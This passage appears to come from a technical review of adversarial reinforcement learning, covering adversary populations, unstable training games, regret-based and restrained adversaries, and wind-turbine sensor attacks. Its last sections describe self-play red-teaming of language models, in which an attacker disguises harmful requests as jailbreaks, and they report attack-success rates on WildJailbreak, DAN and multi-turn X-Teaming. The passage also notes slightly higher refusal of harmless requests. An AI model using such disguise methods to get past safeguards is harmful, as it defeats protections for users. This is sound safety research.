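Vinitsky and colleagues also say that they have no compelling theoretical account of why populations help. Several adversaries may approximate a mixed equilibrium, as in the wind game, or training several may just make it more likely that one of them turns out strong. They propose testing this by giving a single adversary a source of randomness as part of its input. An adversary that saw the result of a coin toss at the start of each walk could learn to blow from the north on heads and the south on tails. If this adversary worked as well as a population, the first explanation would be more likely. If the second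 explanation is right, the protagonist should do equally well against the strongest member of the population alone.

The adversary's past attacks can also provide variety. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, 2021) describes *fictitious self-play*, in which one network learns the most damaging attack on the current protagonist and a second learns to imitate the average of everything the first has done. The protagonist trains against both, so it keeps practising against attacks the first network no longer uses. In an earlier comparison cited in the paper, this method worked better than a single adversary when the adversary was also rewarded for keeping its disturbances small.

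Schott and colleagues' method has no second learner, but it is closer to a worst-case search than to a source of variety. Many protagonists already contain a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward from the current state. The method calculates which small change to the state would lower that estimate fastest, then applies that change in the simulator. Schott and colleagues report larger gains in robustness than from training an adversary. So even if a second learner proves unnecessary, that wouldn't show that variety is what matters.

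### Comparisons since 2025

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee compare several training methods on a simulated pendulum on a cart, with 20 training runs for each. Their domain randomisation varied the masses over ranges that included every mass in the test. Their version of the 2017 adversary pushed on the pendulum with a force of up to 2.5. The random forces were redrawn at every step. The last method rewards the adversary for the damage it does relative to the size of its pushes. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better.

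| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomisation over mass | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Adversary as in 2017 | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary scored by ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation performed best when the masses changed but worst under a strong steady force, which was absent from its training. The variety it trained on did not make it robust to a different kind of disturbance. Training with random forces did badly on both tests, so arbitrary variety is not enough either. Training against the 2017 adversary gave nearly the same results as plain training, which counts against the idea that well-placed outside forces always make a single adversary effective.

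On a harder task with a double pendulum, the random forces did much better. They gave lower costs than both domain randomisation and the 2017 adversary for eight of nine combinations of masses, even though domain randomisation had trained on those masses. The ratio-based adversary still clearly beat random forces when a steady force pushed the pendulum (a cost of 0.62 against 2.54 at a force of 2). Averaged over the changes of mass, its cost was 0.89 against 1.28 for random forces, a difference that could have been due to chance. On this task, random forces therefore provided much of the tolerance to changed masses without any learning by the adversary, and a learned adversary improved on them mainly against steady pushes.

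*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also supports this view. It tested 20 algorithms under 220 altered conditions. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late. When sensor readings were corrupted, the best method was one that had a memory, a penalty on sensitivity, and training against an adversary that falsifies what the robot observes. The same method also did best when motor commands were corrupted, although its adversary had targeted observations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem a method targets does not reliably predict where it will do best.

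Their result does not show that domain randomisation itself beats the 2017 adversary, because they paired domain randomisation with soft actor-critic and the adversary with other learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic's family of algorithms generally scored higher on the walking robots anyway. The randomisation was also narrow on these robots, within 10% of the standard values. The advantage of every kind of robust method shrank as conditions moved further from training. On average, their lead over standard methods fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe.

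A wider range of training conditions is not always better, though the variety view might seem to imply that it is. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) finds that a narrow range often improves on plain training, but widening it can reduce the gain. On one task, policies trained on a narrow range did well even in conditions outside it. Because too much randomisation can make a policy overcautious, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as practical, then randomising what remains uncertain.

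#### Real robots

A policy may need some variety in training to work at all on a physical machine. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained with all randomisation and noise switched off. In simulation it stayed upright about as often as the other policies and was only slightly slower, but on the physical bicycle, policies trained this way vibrated strongly and fell over at once. A comparison in simulation alone would have missed most of the benefit of randomisation. The result shows that variety can be necessary, but the experiment had no adversary, so it does not show whether one could have supplied that variety.

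Perturbations that act only through a real robot's motors can still expose its weak points. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the torques at a humanoid's joints during training. It tests the policies in simulation on soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet, and reports zero-shot transfer to the physical robot. This weakens the objection to Vinitsky and colleagues' choice of controls but does not remove it, because results may differ with another robot and another source of perturbations.

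The argument for using a learned adversary on hardware is that it can learn when to attack. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, argue that domain randomisation cannot identify a policy's specific weaknesses. They also argue that an adversary that attacks at every step is easy to detect, so the robot learns to move defensively instead of correcting the weakness. The robot in the wind similarly adapted to a wind that was always there. Their method penalises the adversary for each attack, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable and then disturb its sensor readings and motor commands together. They report better movement on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, over difficult terrain and in agile whole-body motions.

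*HyperSim* (2026) tested robotic manipulation policies by having a person abruptly move the target object while the robot was reaching for it. Policies whose simulated training data included adversarial trajectories succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained on ordinary simulated data. *HyperSim* attributes the difference to the uncertainty in the adversarial data. Moving the object at random during training might also have supplied some of that uncertainty, but the comparison included no policies trained that way.

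#### Tool-using language models

Variety without an adversary has also helped language models that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters while randomly altering what it observed, which tools it could choose and the feedback it received. The model also coped better with runtime errors, which had not been part of training, closing about 27% of the accuracy gap they had caused. This is probably because it had learned to keep retrying when something went wrong, which helps with many kinds of failure. It did not get better at telling apart tools with the same name, even though training had included examples of that problem.

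## Whether the two learners settle, and how strong the adversary should be

Domain randomisation samples masses and floor conditions independently of what the protagonist does, so it cannot destabilise training by reacting, whereas a learned adversary constantly adapts to the protagonist. This mutual adaptation helps only if the protagonist ends up with a useful policy, and even very small games show how that can fail to happen.

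### Circling and running away

In the simplest such game, the protagonist chooses a number $x$ and the adversary a number $y$. The protagonist earns $xy$ and the adversary earns $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because a player gains by moving whenever the other's number is not zero. Suppose both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same moment:

$$x' = x + 0.1y, \qquad y' = y - 0.1x.$$

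Squaring and adding gives $x'^2 + y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$. Each step takes the pair about 0.5% further from the equilibrium, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.64. The pair has also circled the equilibrium about one and a half times, because each player keeps responding to a position that the other is leaving.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 still increase the distance from the equilibrium by 5%. If the players take turns, as in the loop that Pinto and colleagues used, the distance stops growing, but the pair keeps circling the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance. The average position over a full circle is close to the equilibrium, but a designer who deploys the last policy gets only one point on the circle.

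The failure can be more severe in the one-variable system from earlier, $x' = 1.2x + u + w$. With a penalty of $5w^2$ on the adversary, exact turn-taking brought the players steadily closer to equilibrium. When the penalty is reduced to $4w^2$, an equilibrium still exists at $u = -0.995x$, but turn-taking from the ordinary controller, $u = -0.794x$, breaks down at the adversary's first reply.

Suppose the adversary pushes with $w = 0.594x$. Without the push, the controller would reduce each deviation to 0.406 of its size. The push adds back the other 0.594, so a cart that starts at $x = 1$ stays there. Each step adds $1 + 0.794^2 = 1.63$ to the protagonist's cost, while the adversary's penalty is only $4 \times 0.594^2 = 1.41$. The adversary therefore gains 0.22 at every step, and its total gain grows without limit. If the penalty weight were 5 instead of 4, the same push would incur a penalty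 of 1.76 per step, which is more than the 1.63 it adds to the protagonist's cost.

A somewhat better starting controller does not always help. Against $u = -0.87x$ the adversary has a finite best response, $w = 0.513x$. Its penalty for this push is $1.05x^2$ a step, slightly more than the $x^2$ that the protagonist loses from the deviation. So when the protagonist's turn comes and the adversary is frozen, the protagonist does best to switch off its motor. It then loses control of the cart, whose distance from the mark grows by a factor of 1.71 at each step, but its net cost falls without limit because the adversary keeps pushing and incurring the penalty.

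### Where training has to start

Zhang and colleagues found the same instability in linear-quadratic systems, which, like this one, have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They replace greedy turn-taking with two nested loops of policy gradient steps. According to a published review, the work's main contribution is that the controller stays "robustly stabilizing" while it adapts.

For a linear system, this means that the controller keeps its gain below the bound set by the adversary's penalty, so that no adversary in the game can drive the cost to infinity. A method that preserves this property has to start with it, so the first controller must already withstand the strongest adversary the game allows, even if the resulting cost is high.

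In the one-variable system with a penalty of 4, the condition holds for any feedback $u = -kx$ with $k$ between about 0.86 and 1.36. The ordinary controller has $k = 0.794$, which is too low. Inside the range, the protagonist can lower its worst-case cost in small steps, with the adversary responding fully before each one. That cost is 2.43 at $k = 0.87$, 2.29 at 0.90, 2.21 at 0.95 and 2.19 at the equilibrium. The protagonist never makes a large move against an out-of-date adversary, so it never switches off the motor.

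A designer can also reach the safe range by strengthening the adversary in stages. The ordinary controller meets the condition when the penalty is 5. Training at that penalty leads to $k = 0.946$, which is a safe starting point for training at a penalty of 4.

These results depend on strong assumptions, and the same reviewer pointed out that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies global convergence for actor-critic methods, which train a critic alongside the policy, but it also covers only the linear-quadratic case. A designer training a walking robot can use the advice about starting points but probably can't rely on the guarantee.

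### When the adversary wins too easily

Even if training is stable, an adversary can be too strong for the protagonist to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* observes that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. An adversary that becomes too much stronger than the controller can make the final policy less robust.

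*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the protagonist drives a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates. When the two had opposite rewards, the adversary soon learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. After about 20 iterations, the protagonist's reward had fallen to its lowest possible value, and it stayed there. The protagonist's final policy drove into the end of the ramp.

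If some disturbance makes every policy fail, all policies have the same worst case, so the minimax objective scores them equally, even if one drives well the rest of the time.

A milder version of the objection is that training against an adversary can produce excessive caution. In the one-variable system, cutting the penalty from 5 to 4 raises the nominal cost of the equilibrium feedback from 2.03 to 2.08 but lowers its cost at a true coefficient of 1.7 from 4.39 to 3.95. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely such a large error is, which the minimax criterion does not account for.

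In 2020, Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED, a method that gives the adversary a different reward. As Huang and colleagues describe it, PAIRED replaces return with *regret*, the difference between the highest return any policy could get in the adversary's environment and the return the protagonist gets. An impossible environment has zero regret because no policy could do better in it.

Huang and colleagues generalise this with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the protagonist's return and $V^*$ the best possible return, their adversary maximises

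$$\alpha\,(-J) + (1-\alpha)\,V^*.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the objective is the usual adversary's, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is half the regret. At $\alpha = 0$ the adversary makes the environment as easy as it can. The table shows this for three made-up pushes on a walking robot.

| Push | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Adversary's score, $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
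| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 80 | 30 | −30 | 25 | 80 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | −95 | 2.5 | 100 |

The usual adversary picks the impossible push, while the regret-maximising one picks the hard push, the only one from which the protagonist can still learn much. In this example, the hard push ranks highest for any $\alpha$ between about 0.24 and 0.73. Once the protagonist learns to handle it, its regret shrinks and the adversary has to look for a different push.

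Changing the reward also changes what the policy guarantees. A policy that minimises its greatest regret falls short of the best possible return by no more than a certain amount in every environment, but its return has no guaranteed minimum. This guarantee may be little use to someone who needs the robot to stay upright.

Regret is also hard to measure, since $V^*$ is unknown. Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a third learner, which they call the oracle, in each environment the adversary produces. If the oracle also fails at the hard push and earns 30, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary is not rewarded for finding a case that the protagonist could have learned from.

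In the highway task, a protagonist trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ learned to pass through the middle lane and immediately switch to the far one, out of the other car's way. When Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10, this protagonist scored much better than both the blocked protagonist and one trained without an adversary.

They tested several values of $\alpha$ on a simulated lunar lander whose adversary delayed the engine commands by up to ten steps. Protagonists trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with fixed delays. The protagonist was not robust at 0 and was overly cautious at 0.6 and 1. The useful range was fairly narrow, but a rule that adjusted $\alpha$ automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. Every method did badly when the delay exceeded four steps.

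### Allowing for the adversary's reply

Huang and colleagues also changed how the protagonist learns. They argue that the usual equilibrium treats the players as moving simultaneously, whereas in practice a designer fixes the protagonist's policy before it is tested in the world. A *Stackelberg game* matches this order, with the protagonist moving first and the adversary playing its best response.

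Leading cannot hurt the protagonist if the adversary's best response is always unique. The protagonist can choose its policy from its best ordinary equilibrium and get the same reply from the adversary, so its return is at least as high as in that equilibrium.

In an ordinary gradient step, the protagonist treats the adversary's policy as fixed. In a Stackelberg step, it also allows for how the adversary's best response will shift. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ stand for the two players' parameters and $r(\theta)$ for the adversary's best response, the protagonist follows

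$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}.$$

Huang and colleagues compute $dr/d\theta$ from the second derivatives of the adversary's objective and add a constant $\lambda$ to keep the calculation well behaved. For the game with payoff $xy$, their rule gives

$$x' = x + 0.1\left(y - \frac{x}{\lambda}\right), \qquad y' = y - 0.1x.$$

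The new term pulls $x$ towards zero, because the further $x$ is from zero, the more the adversary will exploit it. With $\lambda = 1$ the spiral turns inwards, and after 100 steps the distance from the equilibrium is roughly a hundredth of its starting value. With $\lambda$ above 10 the spiral turns outwards again, because the rule is then nearly an ordinary gradient step.

On the lunar lander, Huang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.5 and changed only the learning rule. Training was steadier and results varied less with the Stackelberg rule than with two standard ways of alternating the updates. This is better evidence for the rule than the highway results, because the main comparison there changed both the adversary's reward and the learning rule.

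The theory guarantees convergence only to a local solution, and the rule requires a lot of computation. An adversary network with two hidden layers of 64 units has over 5,000 parameters, so its table of second derivatives has more than 25 million entries. Huang and colleagues leave faster approximations to later work.

### Holding the adversary back

Other remedies keep the ordinary learning rules and weaken the adversary in some way until the protagonist is ready. Reddi and colleagues weaken its judgement. Their method, Quantal Adversarial RL or QARL, begins with an adversary that pushes at random and gradually makes it more rational. A temperature $\tau$ controls this through the rule

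$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{J(s,b)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the protagonist's return after push $b$ in state $s$. Suppose one push would cost the protagonist 10 and another 2. At a temperature of 100 the adversary picks the worse push 52% of the time, at 8 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 almost always. Economists call this *bounded rationality*, and a pair of policies that respond to each other in this way is a quantal response equilibrium.

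QARL draws the adversary's temperatures from a distribution and shifts that distribution towards zero after each iteration. It limits the size of each shift, and leaves the distribution where it is if a colder adversary would push the protagonist's expected return below a set minimum.

Randomness may help with circling as well as with difficulty. In the $xy$ game, changing the protagonist's payoff to $xy - 0.1x^2 + 0.1y^2$ gives each player a small incentive to stay near zero. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 then spiral inwards, and after 100 steps the players' distance from the origin is 22% of its starting value. A reward for randomness damps circling in a similar way in many games. But the damping weakens as the temperature falls, so a learner that settled at a high temperature could start circling again at a low one.

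Reddi and colleagues compared the method with others on 15 simulated control tasks. The table gives changes relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary. "Robustness" is the return under altered conditions such as different masses and friction.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary as in 2017 | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Adversarial training with noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
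| Hand-made curriculum of adversary strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic curriculum of maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Every method except QARL lost performance. Reddi and colleagues describe this as a loss of nominal performance and attribute it to strong forces that hindered learning. However, their performance plots show how each protagonist did against a freshly trained adversary, so the first column may reflect more than the performance an undisturbed robot loses by being cautious.

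The methods in the last two rows use the same kind of automatic schedule, but one raises the adversary's maximum force and the other raises its rationality. The protagonist learned much more from full-strength pushes that were often badly aimed than from weak, well-aimed ones, perhaps because the random phase added variety. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to brace one leg against the ground in a side wind and could withstand four times the force it had met in training. The protagonist trained with the 2017 method ended up with a poor policy.

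#### Charging for the size of a push

*Taming the Adversary* makes large pushes less attractive without a schedule. Its method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training or CoDRA, divides the protagonist's total cost $C$ by the total squared size of the pushes $D$. The adversary maximises the logarithm of this ratio, and so follows

$$\frac{\nabla C}{C} - \frac{\nabla D}{D}.$$

A bigger push helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a larger proportion than it raises $D$. Doubling every push multiplies $D$ by four, so the cost has to more than quadruple for that to help. The protagonist improves in the same direction as in ordinary training, and the ratio affects the protagonist only through the pushes it meets.

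In practice the method adds 1 to each denominator, which has the useful side effect of making the adversary more aggressive as the protagonist improves. Suppose the protagonist's cost is $c$ when nothing pushes it, and each unit of $D$ adds a further $d$. The adversary then gains by pushing only if $d$ is greater than about $1 + c$. Early in training $c$ is high, so the adversary has little reason to push, but $c$ falls as the protagonist improves. This resembles the curricula above, but nobody has to choose a schedule.

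On the double pendulum, CoDRA was clearly better than the alternatives. Its nominal cost was 0.08, about a thirteenth of the best result among the five main rivals. Under a steady force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for the 2017 method. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the rivals. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit of 5, CoDRA still had the lowest cost, but only marginally, and the pendulum fell in 78% of episodes. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost of 6.17 was nearly four times the lowest.

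On the single pendulum, CoDRA (the adversary scored by ratio in the earlier table) had no such advantage. *Taming the Adversary* suggests that restraining the adversary matters most when an unrestrained one would do the most harm. A fall ends the episode and brings a penalty on the double pendulum, but not on the single one. However, the two tasks differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot really test that idea.

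#### Sparing a protagonist that is about to fall

In RACER, a method from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, the adversary's restraint depends on the state. Its reward is

$$r_a = -\big(r_p + R(s)\big),$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ measures how close the protagonist is to failing. For a walking robot, $R(s)$ rises as the torso sinks below a safe height, for example. The idea is that a robot which is already falling has little to learn from another shove.

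On a running task, Wu and colleagues compared an adversary that eased off in risky states with one that ignored the risk and one that attacked harder. Easing off led to the highest returns and the least variation, while attacking harder badly disrupted training.

The penalty may have a broader effect than its description suggests, because the adversary maximises its reward over future steps as well and so also loses reward by putting the protagonist at risk in the first place. It could therefore avoid causing the near-falls from which a protagonist would learn to recover, presumably depending on the size of the penalty.

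### Steadier estimates of value

Some of the instability may come from how each learner estimates the value of its actions rather than from the game itself. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because learned critics tend to overestimate. A changing adversary can make the two estimates differ. If one is 100 and the other 60, training uses 60, and a persistent gap keeps the value estimates too low. RACER therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between the critics' estimates, scaled by their typical size.

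An earlier method from largely the same group takes nearly the opposite approach. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, train a larger set of critics and deliberately make them differ, with different starting weights and randomly assigned activation functions. The learner then uses

$$Q = \text{mean} + \beta_n \times \text{standard deviation},$$

with both terms taken over the critics' estimates. The weight $\beta_n$ starts at 1 and decays exponentially towards a small value. Early in training, disagreement between critics makes an action look more attractive, so both learners explore it. Later the estimate is close to a plain average, which varies less than any single critic.

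Both methods build on QARL, and the two sets of experiments used the same random seeds. After training, a new adversary learned to beat each frozen protagonist. The table gives the average return over five runs, with the published spread.

| Task | Adversary as in 2017 | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
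| Hopper, hopping | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | – |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | – | 190 ± 191 |
| Cartpole, swing-up with sparse reward | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | – |
| Cartpole, balancing | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | – | 499 ± 0.3 |

UACER describes the spreads as standard errors and RACER describes them as standard deviations, although both report identical figures for the shared baselines. The spreads must be standard deviations, because returns on these tasks cannot be negative, and five non-negative returns with a mean of 107 cannot have a standard error of 183.

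Read that way, UACER's gains on the walker and the hopping robot are well beyond what chance would explain, and its gain on the swing-up task is fairly convincing. Its gain on the cheetah is within the noise. RACER never leads the best rival by more than about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Neither set of experiments compares UACER and RACER directly, but UACER has the higher average on both tasks they share.

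Oddly, one method gains from making critics differ and the other from making them agree. This may be because averaging many critics and restraining two both reduce error in the final estimate. But the results don't show that the adversary causes the error.

Wu and colleagues also measured stability during training by recording how much the protagonist's average return under altered conditions dropped between successive evaluations. On the walker, the drop was 3.4% for soft actor-critic with no adversary, 3.9% for the 2017 method and 1.7% for UACER. On the hopping task, the drops were 33%, 30% and 28%, in the same order. Most of the fluctuation occurred even without an adversary, so a method that reduces it has not necessarily made the game more stable.

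UACER also claims to inherit a guarantee of convergence to equilibrium from the methods it builds on, including the 2017 one. The linear-quadratic results show that the 2017 method has no such guarantee. UACER's own theorem covers only the accuracy of the value estimate. It assumes that every critic is unbiased and treats the average of a fixed number of critics as exact.

### An arms race between turbines

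*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares three training schedules in a simulation of two wind turbines, one behind the other. The protagonist turns the turbines slightly away from the wind so that the front one's wake misses the one behind, and its reward is the power gained compared with not turning them. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings, by up to 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 metres per second for wind speed, and has the opposite reward.

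In *self-play*, both learners trained together in a single loop. In the *arms race*, each new protagonist trained only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary trained against that protagonist. A third schedule trained each protagonist against adversaries drawn at random from all earlier ones.

Self-play levelled off with the adversary dominating. Quick and colleagues interpreted this as convergence, but a plateau is weak evidence of equilibrium, because the protagonist could equally have stopped getting useful experience, like the car on the blocked ramp. The self-play adversaries looked strongest when tested on protagonists from their own schedule, but the best arms-race adversary did more damage when adversaries were compared across schedules. The self-play adversaries may therefore have dominated partly because their protagonists were weak.

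The arms race did not settle at all. Its adversaries usually beat the protagonists of the same generation, and new protagonists lost skills that earlier ones had. The sixth protagonist could no longer handle ordinary random sensor noise, and the ninth could no longer work with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues think the three schedules would probably never converge.

The arms race nevertheless produced the best controller. In its worst case, the seventh protagonist generated 7.9% more power than the turbines would have without steering, while a controller trained on random sensor noise lost 39%. When one attack made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero, the controller trained on noise turned the turbines so far that a real machine would probably have broken. Against the same adversary, the arms-race controller gained nearly 16%.

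The designers picked that controller by taking, from each schedule, the protagonist with the best average score against that schedule's own adversaries. Training for two more generations would have given them one that failed with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results. Self-play collected its experience from one simulation while the other schedules used six in parallel, so the schedules differed in more than timing.

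### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A smooth training curve cannot tell a designer whether two learners have reached equilibrium. What each player could still gain by changing can. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ are the final policies, the relevant quantity is

$$\text{gap} = \max_{\mu} J(\mu,\hat\nu) - \min_{\nu} J(\hat\mu,\nu).$$

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the one-variable system with a penalty of 5, the gap is the difference in costs described earlier, which falls from 0.233 after the protagonist's first reply to 0.011 after its third.

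With neural networks, researchers have to estimate each term by training a new opponent. The tests of QARL, UACER and RACER against fresh adversaries estimate the second term. Estimating the first would require training a fresh protagonist against the final adversary, and the published scores do not include that. UACER's return of 342 on the walker is higher than its rivals' returns, but without an estimate of the first term, nobody can tell whether the best attainable worst-case return is 350 or 700.

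A large measured gap proves that the learners are not at equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the trained opponents are weaker than the best possible ones. Huang and colleagues also point out that, with policy networks, the best worst-case return generally depends on which player commits first. When it does, no pair of single policies is an equilibrium, and the gap can never reach zero however long training lasts.

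Judging by the turbines, training can produce a useful protagonist even if it never settles. It is less clear whether getting closer to equilibrium helps with disturbances that the adversary could not produce. In the one-variable system, the protagonist that had overreacted to its first adversary outperformed the equilibrium policy under one large modelling error. To find out whether this is common, researchers could save protagonists throughout a single training run, estimate the gap for each, and compare the gaps with the protagonists' returns under held-out conditions.

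## Whether an adapting adversary teaches more than a fixed one

A fixed adversary can't make the protagonist cycle through the same strategies, and it takes less compute because it isn't trained alongside the protagonist. A designer therefore needs a good reason to let the adversary keep learning. Work on language models offers the most direct evidence, because researchers can train the same defender once against a learning attacker and once against a fixed one.

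A fixed attacker can be a stored list of attacks, a model with no training in attacking, or a skilled attacker that has stopped learning. A learning attacker may produce a better defender than a stored list simply because its attacks are stronger or more varied, so the fairest comparison would be with a skilled attacker that has stopped learning. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their object detectors, but the main comparisons on language models have used weaker fixed attackers.

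### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues, who proved the safety theorem discussed earlier, compared a learning attacker with a fixed set of prompts. They use one network for both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker rewrites a plain request to disguise it, and the defender replies to the rewritten request. Each role reasons privately before its turn and passes only the final text to the other. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

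Liu and colleagues drew 26,000 requests from the public dataset WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. When the attacker gets a harmless request, it tries to make it look so suspicious that the defender refuses. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All five became harder to attack. On WildGuardTest, a standard set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell by between 33% and 71%.

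The static defenders learned from fixed prompts by the same reinforcement learning method. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of defender with and without *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model also learns to imitate its own earlier answers to ordinary requests, which helps it stay good at conversation. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

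| Test | Before training | Static | Self-play | Static, fine-tuned | Self-play, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench, attack success | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN, attack success | 21.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
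| Conversation score | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

DAN is a set of prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. The harmless requests in the fifth row look harmful. The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

With fine-tuning, self-play cut attack success by about a third on WildGuardTest and about a quarter on WildJailbreak compared with static training, but the two did equally well on DAN. Without fine-tuning, self-play was far ahead on all four sets, including DAN, but both defenders became much worse at conversation. Fine-tuning restored the conversation score but made the self-play defender somewhat less robust, while the static defender lost little robustness. Self-play also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a small part of its advantage may come from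 refusing more often in general.

During training, the static defender soon gave almost no harmful replies to the prompts it trained on, and then did worse on the test sets. The self-play defender started badly and improved steadily. The mutual-adaptation view predicts this pattern.

Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, but the extra samples are probably the attacker's own turns. Half of the requests go through the attacker, so every 100 requests produce 100 defender turns and 50 attacker turns. If that accounts for the extra samples, both defenders answered the same number of prompts. The attacker's turns could still have contributed to self-play's advantage, because the two roles share a network and practice at disguising requests may help the defender recognize disguised ones. That benefit would come from playing both roles and would not require the opponent to adapt.

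The content of the static prompts is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues describe them as attacks, but the training requests they list are all plain, and they kept WildJailbreak's disguised requests for testing. A defender trained only on plain requests would have had little to learn, because before this training the model already gave harmful replies to only 2.2% of the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest. If the static prompts were all plain, the experiment compared practice on disguised attacks with no such practice, and training on a fixed list of good disguises might have closed much of the gap.

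After self-play, the models were still weak against at least one kind of attack. X-Teaming, an automated method that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded against the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, in 88%, 88% and 76% of cases before training and in 62%, 80% and 66% afterward. Each figure covers only 50 harmful requests, so the drop from 44 successes to 40 against the middle model could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues compared these models with the originals, not with static defenders, so the test shows how much risk remained but not whether adaptation helped.

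### Rewards that are not opposites

Several researchers doubt that the attacker and defender should have exactly opposite rewards or share a network. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate models whose goals only partly conflict. They argue that a zero-sum game is too easy for the attacker, which can win by confusing the defender until it writes nonsense.

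Suppose the attacker has disguised a harmful request, and the defender scores 1 for a safe and useful reply and 0 for anything else.

| Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker with the opposite reward | Attacker rewarded for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and useful | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker whose reward is the opposite of the defender's gains as much from making the defender produce nonsense as from making it produce a harmful reply, and nonsense may be easier to cause. The defender would then train mostly on confusing text and get little practice against cleverly disguised requests. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker can succeed only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. This resembles the regret-based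 reward in the highway example, which also gave the adversary no credit for cases that could not teach the protagonist anything.

The objection applies less to the game that Liu and colleagues actually played. Their classifier scores harm and refusal separately, so a defender that answers a harmful request with nonsense loses the reward for refusing but earns the reward for avoiding harm. The attacker therefore gains more by eliciting a harmful reply than by eliciting nonsense, provided the classifier recognises nonsense as harmless.

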